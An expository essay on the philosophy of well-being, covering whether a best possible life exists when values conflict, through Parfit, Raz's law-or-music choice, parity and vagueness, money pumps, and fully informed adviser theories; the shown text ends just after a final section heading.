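# Whether a person's best possible life can be defined and identified when values conflict

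## What it would take for one life to be best for a person

A person's best life is a life they could have led that is at least as good for them as every other life they could have led. The idea belongs to the philosophy of well-being, the part of ethics that studies what is good for people, as distinct from what is right or admirable. Much of the modern discussion starts from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), a short appendix to the British philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asked what would make someone's life go as well as possible for that person, sorted the possible answers into three families, and declined to choose among them.

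A "life" in this sense is a complete history from birth to death. An answer to Parfit's question ranks whole histories, since a splendid decade may lead to greater losses later. Such a ranking may have no best life at the top, or it may have one that nobody can identify.

### Good for whom, and in what sense

Haybron (2020), in the draft book chapter *The Concept of a Good Life*, imagines Andreas, a guitar maker with a terminal diagnosis who wants to know whether he should be glad of the course his life took. Andreas spent his career trying to build instruments as close to perfect as he could. The work taxed him and his family and never paid very well, and for most of his life he was irritable and prone to worry. He could have built merely excellent guitars for a larger firm nearby, and he believes he would have been better off doing so, but he is still proud of the path he took. In the end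 he suspects that the two lives are about on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

Andreas reaches that verdict by weighing everything that matters about a life. Haybron uses "good life" for this overall judgement and "well-being" for the narrower question of what benefits the person living it. Andreas's answer to the narrower question is the job at the firm. His difficulty comes from weighing well-being against excellence, so it doesn't yet show that no life was best *for him*.

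But the conflict can recur within well-being. If achievement is part of what is good for people, the guitars count towards Andreas's own good, and he still has to weigh them against the worry. Some readers of Aristotle would go further and treat well-being, properly understood, as the same thing as the good life. Haybron replies that the ancient philosophers had a theory of well-being in the modern sense and assumed that nothing else could matter ultimately in a person's life.

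Being morally good is also different from being good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people who receive the money, but may or may not be good for the giver. Even if the giver does benefit, that benefit is distinct from the gift's moral goodness.

Meaning is harder to separate from well-being. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* (2022) presents Kierkegaard and Emily Dickinson as people whose lives were unhappy and highly meaningful, perhaps because of the same traits. But a defender of well-being can answer that writing great philosophy or poetry was good for them. In *The Good Life Paradox*, Hammerton concedes that the same goods, such as love, knowledge and achievement, seem to contribute to both meaning and well-being. He suggests that meaning depends on the total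 amount of good in a life, while well-being also depends on balance. One of his examples is Parfit, who played jazz trumpet, wrote poetry and edited a student magazine in his youth, but later gave up almost everything except philosophy and even ate the same food every day to save time. Hammerton thinks this choice made Parfit's life extraordinarily meaningful, but doubts that it was the best life for him.

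### Three accounts of well-being

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, each experience counts according to its duration and intensity, so lives can be ranked by adding up their experiences. But quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy don't seem to share any single feeling that one could add up. Parfit instead defined pleasures as experiences a person wants while having them, and the stronger the want, the greater the pleasure. He cites Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's definition, the torment was the better state for Freud to be in. Robert Nozick raised a more damaging objection with his experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifelong illusion of, say, writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to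 plug in, apparently because they care about more than how life feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cautions against treating this as a quick refutation, since hedonists can argue that people who value real activities for their own sake end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure itself.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. This explains why the experience machine would fail a would-be novelist, who wants to write a novel and not to hallucinate writing one. But it is hard to decide which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. If the stranger later recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better, so he considers counting only desires about one's own life. He then imagines a drug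 that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, an intense and easily satisfied desire for another dose. If we add up satisfied desires, addiction makes the person's life better. Parfit found that absurd and concluded that the preferences that count are those about one's life, or some part of it, taken as a whole. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the drug case is coherent. He argues that someone who badly wants the injection, and still wants it while getting it, is enjoying it by Parfit's own definition of pleasure, which makes the habit much like drinking coffee every morning.

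Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The view gains support from John Rawls's case of a gifted mathematician who understands all the options and still prefers to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass. A list theorist can call that life a waste, which is difficult for a desire theorist to do. Critics find the list elitist because it credits people with goods that they neither enjoy nor want. Parfit ended his appendix with a compromise on which knowledge or love benefits a person only when the person also strongly wants it. His threefold division of theories of well-being has become standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader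 classification.

Plato and Aristotle both thought that the philosopher's life was the best kind of human life, and that other lives were worth leading in so far as they came near it. Aristotle argued that reasoning is the characteristic activity of human beings, so the human good lies in reasoning well, in accordance with the virtues. The usual objection is that even if reasoning well makes someone a good specimen of humanity, it doesn't follow that it makes their life good for them. Most philosophers now accept that many things are good for people and that no single way of living is the ideal for everyone. This makes lives harder to rank, because a judge can no longer just ask how close each one comes to a single ideal. One life may have more knowledge but less friendship than another, and the judge has to decide how much each good counts.

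### The four requirements

A claim that some particular life is the best one for a person therefore needs four things behind it.

1. A set of available lives, counted from a stated starting point. Andreas at twenty could still have joined the firm, whereas Andreas at his diagnosis can choose only how to spend what remains.
2. A standard, meaning a specification of what is good for the person and how much each good counts.
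3. Knowledge of counterfactuals, of how the lives not lived would have gone. Andreas believes that he would have been happier at the firm, but he never worked there.
4. A way to handle conflict, for the case where two defensible standards rank the same lives differently.

A person may have no best life if there is no adequate standard for comparing lives, or if different standards conflict. Not knowing how the person's other possible lives would have gone can only keep us from identifying the best one, at least if there is some fact about how they would have gone.

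A person can be glad of a life from beginning to end and still have missed a better one. Parfit describes an evening on which he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If lack of regret showed which evening was better, each would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit instead considers the preferences he would have had in each alternative and how strong they would have been.

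Heathwood accepts this, along with an uncomfortable implication. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want all of them. If the pill works well enough, you would satisfy far more of your desires in the new life than in the old one. Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for you. He also says that he would turn down the offer, and that doing so does not seem irrational.

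### Best lives and maximal lives

Once the standard for comparing lives is settled, whether a best life exists depends on how that standard ranks them. A ranking is complete if, of any two lives, one is better or the two are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever life A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. If the set of lives is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive, there is always a best life. Someone could find it by comparing two lives, keeping one that is at least as good as the other, comparing that one with a third, and so on through the whole set. Transitivity guarantees that the last life kept is at least as good as every life rejected. Some of the rejected lives may be equally good, so there may be more than one best life.

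If the ranking is incomplete, a best option is not guaranteed to exist. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) observed that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) illustrated the logic with three options. If x and y are both better than z, but neither x nor y is at least as good as the other, then both are *maximal*, meaning that no option is better than either, but neither is best. A finite set with a transitive ranking always contains at least one maximal option and may contain many.

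Sen has in mind cases where someone has reasoned as far as possible and still cannot put either x or y above the other or call them equal. This gap need not come from laziness or from the lack of a common unit. Sen points out that people who love bananas and hate apples choose between them easily without measuring the two on one scale. He separates these cases from those where the gap is provisional and more information would close it. Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, probably faced a provisional gap, since one stack was very likely larger. Sen advises the ass to eat from either. This is sound advice about choosing, and it would help Andreas too, but following it does not make a maximal life a best one.

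A person may also have no best life because the possible improvements never end. Heathwood starts from fifty superb years and compares them with a life twice as long in which each year is about 95 per cent as good. The longer life seems better, and doubling the length again with the same small loss of quality seems to improve it further. If one simply multiplies years by quality, each step raises the total by a factor of 1.9. Heathwood uses the chain against Parfit, who denied that an immensely long and barely worthwhile life could be better than the fifty good years. If the chain never stops, it also means that every life in it is followed by a better one, so none is best or even maximal. Death stops the chain for actual people, and treating the lives open to a mortal as a very large finite set seems a fair simplification.

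### An example with numbers

Suppose that a person has three available lives and a standard with two goods on it, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Life | Achievement | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Let achievement carry a share *w* of the total weight, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let companionship carry the rest. The weighted totals are then:

- A: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*
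- B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*
- C: 3*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + *w*

C is worse than both of the others whatever *w* is, because each of them has more of both goods. A is better than B only when 3 + 6*w* is greater than 8 − 3*w*, so *w* must exceed 5/9, or roughly 56 per cent. At exactly 5/9, A and B are tied for best.

A range of weights can be enough to identify the best life. If the person is sure that achievement deserves between 60 and 80 per cent of the weight, A is best. If careful thought can only narrow the range to between 40 and 60 per cent, A is best on some of those weights and B on others. If there is a true weight within that range but the person doesn't know it, a best life exists but the person doesn't know which it is. If there is no true weight, A and B are both maximal and no life is best. Two people who accept the same scores can also disagree about the weights, and so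 about which life is best.

The 5/9 figure depends on how companionship is scored. If every companionship score is doubled, their order stays the same, but A needs more than 5/7 of the weight to win. The threshold is therefore meaningful only if there is a scale for comparing a point of achievement with a point of companionship. Eliminating C requires no such scale, only the order within each column.

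A weighted sum also cannot account for balance. Hammerton suggests that a well-rounded life containing 98 units of good could be better for a person than a lopsided one containing 100. No choice of weights can capture this, because balance is a feature of the whole life rather than another item in it. One could account for balance by subtracting a penalty for the gap between the two scores. With *w* at 0.6, A leads B by 6.6 to 6.2 before any penalty. Subtracting a quarter of each life's gap from its total puts B ahead by 5.45 to 5.1. Subtracting the whole gap keeps B first, at 3.2, but also puts C, at 1.6, above A, at 0.6, although A has more of both goods than C.

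## Law or music: when neither of two careers is better

When someone cannot say which of two lives is better, the two may be tied, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a case in which they apparently aren't. A person has to choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and would succeed at either. Neither career seems better for her. If the law firm raised its offer slightly, the law career still wouldn't seem better. But if the two had been tied, any improvement to one would have put it ahead.

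### The small-improvement argument

Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument. Here, Law and Music are the two careers, and Law+ is the same law career with a somewhat higher salary. The argument has five steps.

1. Law is neither better nor worse for her than Music.
2. Law+ is better for her than Law.
3. Law+ is not better for her than Music.
4. If Law and Music were equally good, anything better than Law would also be better than Music. Law+ would then be better than Music, which contradicts step 3. So Law and Music are not equally good.
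5. So Law is not better than Music, not worse than Music, and not equally good.

The argument works only if all five steps use the same standard, which here is how good the life is for the person who leads it. Step 2 is false if the extra money does nothing for her well-being, and step 3 is probably false if the money is enough to transform her life. Chang stresses the need for a single standard because some earlier versions of the argument added a bonus, such as a dollar or a beach holiday, that may have been irrelevant to the original comparison. She also cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people make judgements in this pattern. That is evidence that steps 1 and 3 are natural to believe, but it doesn't show that they are true.

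Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, varies the salary over its whole range in a choice between an adventurous career and a secure one, and the same method works for Raz's case. With Music held fixed, suppose that Law is clearly worse for her than Music if it pays below about £60,000 a year, clearly better if it pays above about £150,000, and that in between she can't put either first. The two careers could tie at only one salary, so a tie can't explain the whole middle range. Philosophers have offered four main explanations of that range.

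| Explanation | In the middle range | Consequence for a best life |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One career is better, or they tie, but she doesn't know which | It exists but is unknown |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that Law is better | It is indeterminate which life is best |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds | Both lives can be maximal, but neither is best |
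| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but a fourth comparison holds | Both lives can be maximal, but neither is best |

### Ignorance

If ignorance is the explanation, Law and Music are equally good at one exact salary, and the middle range is wide because she knows little about where that salary lies. Step 1 or step 3 is then false, but she can't tell which. She may lack facts, such as how often an orchestra would hire her. She may also be unsure how much making music matters compared with financial security.

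Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She can hardly be wrong about what tastes better to her at that moment, so something other than ignorance must explain her judgments.

The example shows that the pattern can arise without ignorance, but it doesn't transfer easily to careers, because the diner has tasted both dishes and Raz's chooser has lived neither life. Chang adds that people can be practically certain, meaning confident enough to act given the stakes, that two options are not equal and that neither is better. But she also says that higher stakes call for more confidence, and the stakes in choosing a career are high.

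Suppose the chooser knew every detail of both careers and still couldn't rank them. Missing facts about the careers would not be the reason. She might still not know how much each good counts, and the small-improvement argument doesn't rule that out. She would then have a best life that she couldn't identify, like someone who doesn't know the true weight of achievement against companionship.

### Vagueness

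Broome compares "better" with "redder". He takes a row of colour patches running from red through orange to yellow and compares each with a single reddish-purple patch. The patches at the red end are redder than the purple one, and the purple one is redder than those at the yellow end. For some patches in the middle, the question of which is redder has no determinate answer, and looking harder won't produce one. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. In the middle range of salaries, it is neither true nor false that Law is better than Music, and neither true nor false that Music is better than Law. Steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are therefore too strong, since it is also neither true nor false that Law+ is better than Music.

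Broome first supposes the opposite, that throughout the middle range it is plainly false that either career is better. The edges of the range should still be fuzzy, since it is hard to believe that one extra pound of salary changes Law from "not better" to "better". At a salary on the fuzzy upper edge, near £150,000, it is false that Music is better, but not false that Law is better. Broome holds that this asymmetry is enough to make Law better, a claim he calls the collapsing principle. He illustrates it with Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. If it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye, the next suburb should obviously go to Exe. By the same reasoning, Law is better at the salary near £150,000, so the edge is not fuzzy after all. If it is plainly false throughout a range that either career is better, the range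 must have perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds that implausible, because nobody could detect where they are.

Much depends on the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several philosophers who have proposed counterexamples to it. The principle also causes trouble for Broome's own view, because it implies a sharp boundary between salaries at which "Law is better" is true and salaries at which it is not true. He accepts this only as the lesser evil. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how a formal model can include both vague comparisons and genuine gaps, so accepting vagueness may not require rejecting gaps. But the vagueness view can also do without the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues on other grounds that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases.

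Chang has a different objection. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate what to choose, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which would not explain why such choices are hard. This seems too quick, because a person might find it hard to settle a question arbitrarily when the rest of her life depends on it.

If "better" is vague, whether there is a best life depends on how one treats vague statements. According to supervaluation, the most widely held theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. In the earlier example with achievement and companionship, each weight between 40 and 60 per cent could be one acceptable way of making "better" precise. On each weight, some life is best, so it is true that there is a best life. But A is best on some weights and B on others, so it is not true of either that it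 is the best. More information wouldn't settle which is best, because there is no further fact to discover. This result assumes that every acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, an assumption Broome finds reasonable but does not claim to prove.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepted all five steps. It is false that Law is better, false that Music is better and false that they are equal, and in his view no other comparison holds between them. He still thought the chooser could decide rationally, because she has good reasons for each career. Her wanting one career could even settle the choice, although he denied that wanting something is a reason to have it.

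Chang objects that this either counts the want twice or changes the question. If the person's want is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and the option she wants was better all along. If it is irrelevant, bringing it in later replaces the original choice with a different one. The objection is especially hard to answer for anyone who combines Raz's position with a desire theory of well-being, since on that theory a person's wants help determine which life is better for her.

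Chang's main argument that such options are comparable is the chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Mozart and Michelangelo but which also applies to careers. For a clarinettist who plays badly, rarely finds work and hates the travelling, law is clearly better than music, so the two careers are comparable. We can then improve the music career in small steps, each in a single respect, until it becomes the successful career in Raz's example. Chang assumes that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Law and Music are therefore still comparable at the end of the chain. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

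The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does. Chang also has to accept that a small step can change how two careers compare, because Law is better at the start of the chain and not better at the end. If a small improvement can end Law's advantage, it isn't obvious why one couldn't also end comparability.

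Chang also describes parity directly, in terms of the difference in value between two things. One is better if the difference favours it, they are equally good if the difference is zero, and they are on a par if there is a difference but it favours neither. She expects parity between things that are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in kind, like an original but poorly developed essay and a solid but derivative one that both earn a B. Parity is not transitive, because Law+ can be on a par with Music, and Music with Law, while Law+ is better than Law.

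Parfit's related idea of imprecise comparability is that one thing can be better than another by an amount that no unit could measure. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that achieving a lifetime's goal does far more for a life than eating a gourmet meal, and that no number of units expresses how much more. But Parfit seems to keep "better", "worse" and "equal" as the only basic relations, while Chang adds a fourth, parity. Rabinowicz offers a plainer account of what parity might be, on which two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

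A best life has to be at least as good as every alternative, and a life that is on a par with another, or incomparable with it, doesn't meet that condition. Chang thinks the distinction between parity and incomparability matters for choice, because she holds that no one can choose rationally between incomparable options. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), however, conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

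### Two steps to a worse life

If Law and Music are incomparable or on a par, the ranking of her possible lives is incomplete. The main argument against such gaps in a person's preferences is that they let her move, by steps that each seem permissible, to something worse than what she had.

Suppose she holds the law firm's offer. Someone invites her to exchange it for a place in an orchestra, and she agrees because Music is not worse than Law. The same person then offers her a slightly worse-paid law job, Law−, in exchange for the orchestra place, and she agrees again because Law− is not worse than Music. She now has Law−, although she could have kept Law. If she then pays a small fee to get Law back, the cycle can begin again. Philosophers call this kind of scheme a money pump.

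Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this version doesn't force her to lose anything, since she could stop at Music. He thinks the mistake lies in the first exchange, which might lead to something worse than Law and can't lead to anything she prefers to it. A cautious person would therefore refuse. But he then constructs a series of offers in which the same caution makes her worse off. Let Law−− pay even less than Law−, and let Music− be slightly worse than Music. She holds Law and knows that she will face these choices in order:

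1. Accept Law−, or go on to choice 2.
2. Accept Law−−, or go on to choice 3.
3. Accept Music, or go on to choice 4.
4. Accept Music−, or keep Law.

She reasons backwards from the last choice. At choice 4 she might accept Music− or keep Law, since neither is better. Refusing Music at choice 3 could therefore leave her with Music−, which is worse than Music, or with Law, which she doesn't prefer to Music. So she would accept Music at choice 3. Choice 2 is then in effect a choice between Law−− and Music, and she might take either. Refusing Law− at choice 1 could therefore leave her with Law−−, which is worse than Law−, or with Music, which she doesn't prefer to Law−. So she accepts Law− at once, although she could have kept Law by refusing every offer.

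A resolute chooser would plan at the start to refuse everything and keep Law at choice 4, and she would stick to that plan. She would never choose an option she ranks below another. Gustafsson rules out this reply by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open should guide a choice. In the two-step case, Law is no longer available when she considers Law−, so he treats its loss as a sunk cost. On this view, her earlier plan can't make it irrational to accept Law−, or to accept Music− at choice 4 in the longer series. He also argues that even someone who is certain what she will do later must be cautious. That is hard to accept in the longer series, where it means that someone sure she would keep Law should take a pay cut to protect herself from her own future choice.

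Other replies appeal to the choices she has already made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that choosing one career over another also means choosing it over any worse version of the other. Someone who gives up Law for Music has therefore already decided against Law−. She may change her mind and end up worse off, but that isn't irrational if she disowns the earlier decision. It would be puzzling only if she endorsed both decisions at once. Hsieh adds that a career needs continued engagement to succeed, so constantly switching between careers is much like choosing neither.

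Hsieh's point is even stronger when we compare complete lives, because nobody can exchange one complete life for another halfway through. Someone who leaves law for an orchestra and later returns to law at lower pay has led a single life that includes both changes. If that life is worse for her than staying in law, it isn't maximal, and she could have ruled it out by comparing whole lives at the start. The two-step argument shows that choosing a maximal option at each stage need not produce a maximal life, but it doesn't show that Law and Music must be equal or that one must be better. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rational people must prefer. The person choosing could satisfy it by adopting a firm preference for Law, but whether that would make Law better for her is a separate question.

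### Committing to a career

Chang thinks a person can change what she has most reason to do by making a commitment. Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts independent of the person's will, from will-based reasons, which the person creates. When the given reasons for two careers are on a par, the chooser can commit to some feature of one of them, such as the security of law or the excitement of making music. That feature then gives her a new, will-based reason, and she may have most reason overall to choose that career. Chang says people do something similar when they commit to a partner or a cause.

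A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from a resolute plan because it doesn't bind the person in the future, and she can withdraw it a moment later. This limits its use against money pumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents will-based reasons as a way of making sure that a person sticks to her choice, but they can do that only while she remains committed. People also don't have to commit at all. Chang allows that they may drift into a career because it is easy or pleases their parents, and she doesn't consider this irrational.

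A person can have most reason to choose a life without that life being best for her. The two are connected only if the standard of well-being gives some weight to her commitments. A desire theory could do so by counting what she wants for her life as a whole, and a list theory could count success in projects that she has made her own. On such a standard, Music could become best for her because she committed herself to it, and Law could have become best if she had committed herself to that instead. No adviser, however well informed, could have identified her best life beforehand, because her commitment would be part of what made it best. Someone who entered either career without committing herself to it might have only a maximal life.

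The obvious objection is that this lets people create reasons at will. Chang raises a version of it against followers of Kant who trace all practical reasons to the will, since without further limits a person could give herself reasons to maim or murder. Chang's own view avoids this because commitments can create reasons only when the given reasons are on a par. A commitment could not make the miserable clarinet career better than Law. But within the middle range of salaries, a person would still have a great deal of freedom. She could commit herself to Law on Monday and to Music on Tuesday, and each time she would have most reason to do what she had just decided. If she can cancel her reasons so easily, she has little basis for thinking that either choice was a mistake.

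## The fully informed adviser: what a person would want with complete knowledge

Committing to something doesn't correct a person's mistakes about it. Many philosophers therefore tie a person's good to what that person would want with full knowledge of the facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even knowing how distasteful Lonnie would find them. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore what is good for Lonnie.

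Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same state who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad's wants matched his interests better, perhaps only by luck. Even if Lonnie had convinced himself that milk would help, he would have felt no better.

### Four versions of the idea

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, considered the view that a person's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes Sidgwick's requirement of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", which means the person must feel what each outcome would be like as well as know that it would happen. The view idealises foresight and imagination, and the desires that count are the person's own present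 ones.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), identifies a person's good with a rational plan of life. He first rules out plans that use poor means to the person's ends or achieve less than another plan would. Several plans usually remain, none better than the others. The rational plan is the one the person would choose for themselves from these after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and considering what it would be like to carry out each plan.

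Richard Brandt starts from individual desires. In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which needs no therapist, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Brandt counts the desires the actual person would have after it, and he includes only information available in that person's time. According to gwern's online survey of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, Don Loeb objected that limiting information to the science of the day makes a person's good depend too much on when they live. If nobody in Lonnie's day understood dehydration, his craving for milk might pass Brandt's test even though the milk would make him ill.

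Railton removes that limit. His adviser has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about the person's body, psychology, history and circumstances, and never errs about the means to an end. Railton's standard is what the adviser would want to want if he were in the actual person's place, not what he wants for himself. Someone who knows everything has no use for more information, so if the adviser's own wants were the standard, learning would never be good for anybody.

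Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a labourer whose fully informed self would love mathematics. That love doesn't show that mathematics is good for the labourer. On Railton's version of the full-information theory, it matters only if the informed self would also want the labourer, as he is, to take up mathematics. Shemmer adds that this adviser can't reasonably want the labourer to have a desire that would be irrational for him, so the adviser can recommend only what he could reliably explain to the labourer.

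### Why better-informed wishes should count

David Enoch asks why anyone who grounds a person's good in desires should prefer informed desires to actual ones. People check a watch's battery because they want the watch to match the real time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading made it three o'clock, a weak battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's desires seems to make sense only if something is already good for them, which their desires can match. Desires would then be evidence of what is good for the person, not what makes it good.

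Sobel replies that misinformed people want an option only as they wrongly imagine it. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so the marriage she imagines isn't available. Accurate information would let her form a desire about the real option, and requiring it doesn't assume any answer about what she ought to want. Sobel compares this to a fair test of ice cream, in which the tasters clean their palates and start equally hungry. The test's designers can see why these precautions matter without knowing anybody's favourite flavour.

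This defence depends on idealisation providing an accurate forecast, and Sobel says an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide one.

### From one drink to a whole life

Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, so Lonnie-Plus only has to correct his choice of means. Donald Hubin relies on desires like this one, for things a person already wants for their own sake, and uses information to show how to satisfy them. Someone choosing between law and music is partly choosing what to care about for its own sake, and it is less clear how more information should affect that choice. Zhuang (2025) makes a related criticism of Railton, arguing that for interests that don't serve any further interest, the full-information account either cannot easily explain why the adviser's verdict should matter to the person or becomes circular.

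Railton thinks the adviser's views generate a ranking of what is better or worse for the person, so in principle the adviser could rank whole lives. But to do so, the adviser would have to know what each life would be like from the inside. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this requirement makes the approach "unworkable".

Sobel's argument begins with the claim that a person can't evaluate some lives without experiencing them. One possibility is for the adviser to live the lives one after another and remember them all, but each life would then change how the next one feels. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, which an adviser who remembers many others can't experience as a first. Similarly, an adviser who has spent forty years in law can't find out how a first audition feels to a nervous 22-year-old. If the adviser lived the music career first, it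 would distort the experience of law instead. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and the choice of order could affect the verdict.

The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Each life would feel as it should while it lasted, but the adviser would compare them only afterwards, while remembering them all at once. In a LessWrong post about Sobel's objections, crazy88 and a co-author explain that suddenly recalling a life alongside all the others may be very different from living it. A devout life might seem naive to someone who also remembers decades of contented atheism, although it never felt naive at the time.

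Sobel adds that the procedure might drive the adviser insane. Stipulating a sane adviser may not help, because anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her might be unable to stay sane. The adviser could also become too used to excellence. After sampling superb lives, he might see her ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. But he would be reacting to the contrast, and her life could still be well worth living.

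gwern's survey includes several replies. Anton Tupa rejects the starting point and doubts that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it. This is easier to believe about a salary than about grief. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives two at a time, with a points system to deal with ties, and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. gwern is willing to let the adviser make mistakes, on the grounds that a judge using any moral system may make them.

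But if the adviser can be mistaken about a person's good, something besides his verdict must settle what that good is. His verdict can still be a guide to that good, but it can't define it. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish a definition of a person's good, which must give a plausible answer in every case, from a method of learning about it, perhaps by machine, which only needs to be reasonably accurate.

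Railton can keep the definition by relying less on the adviser. In his view, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and the adviser's wish only reflects those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a person who knew all the relevant physics might put the probability of some event at one fifth, but their judgement wouldn't make it one fifth. Railton thinks that with a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, we could work out a person's interests directly, without the imaginary adviser.

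Nobody has such a theory for whole lives. Railton suggests that we could approach full information through many small changes in belief, since we often know how a small change would affect what someone wants. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if". Sobel's serial adviser gives a reason to think the order does matter. Sobel nevertheless said in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being available.

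### How the facts are represented

The same facts may not always lead a person to the same verdict. Velleman (1988) argues against Brandt that a fact can affect a person's desires differently depending on how she represents it, and that requiring vividness doesn't pick out one correct representation. Suppose an orchestra job would keep a clarinettist away from home for 150 nights a year. She could think about the number, picture a child's birthday party without her, or picture an audience in Vienna giving her orchestra a standing ovation. All three representations could be accurate, but each might lead her to rank music differently against law.

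Sobel's idea of a perfect forecast offers part of an answer. She has more reason to rely on a representation that matches how those nights would actually feel than on one that doesn't. But some facts that may matter to her, such as whether her colleagues' admiration is sincere, would never enter her experience, and the forecast doesn't settle how vividly she should imagine those. Anyone comparing two whole careers also has to work from a summary or a memory, which leaves out most of each career.

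### Why the person should listen

Connie Rosati asks why the actual person should care what the adviser wants, even if the adviser overcomes all these difficulties. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to feel how much this hurts them. An adviser would need that empathy to fully understand the hurt, and so might want her to be gentler. The adviser's wish may matter no more to her than the tastes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would matter to someone who hates chocolate.

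Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. Normally, a person must already be of a certain kind to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he might have no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows such a being is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible.

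In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the question about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the blunt friend already wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a more empathetic adviser. This answer works only for people who hold the relevant ideal, so someone who is content to be blunt could still dismiss the advice.

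Another reply is to idealise less. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such an account, because she herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Bernard Williams and David Lewis also require less than full information. Williams asks that people have no false beliefs, and Lewis asks that they imagine their options accurately, but not that they know every truth about them. These limits don't matter for Lonnie, who only needs to learn what milk would do to him, but they matter more when comparing whole lives. If the blunt friend can't grasp what a life of sympathy is like from within, an adviser with the same limits can't fully compare that life with the friend's own.

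### Resonance and the grass counter

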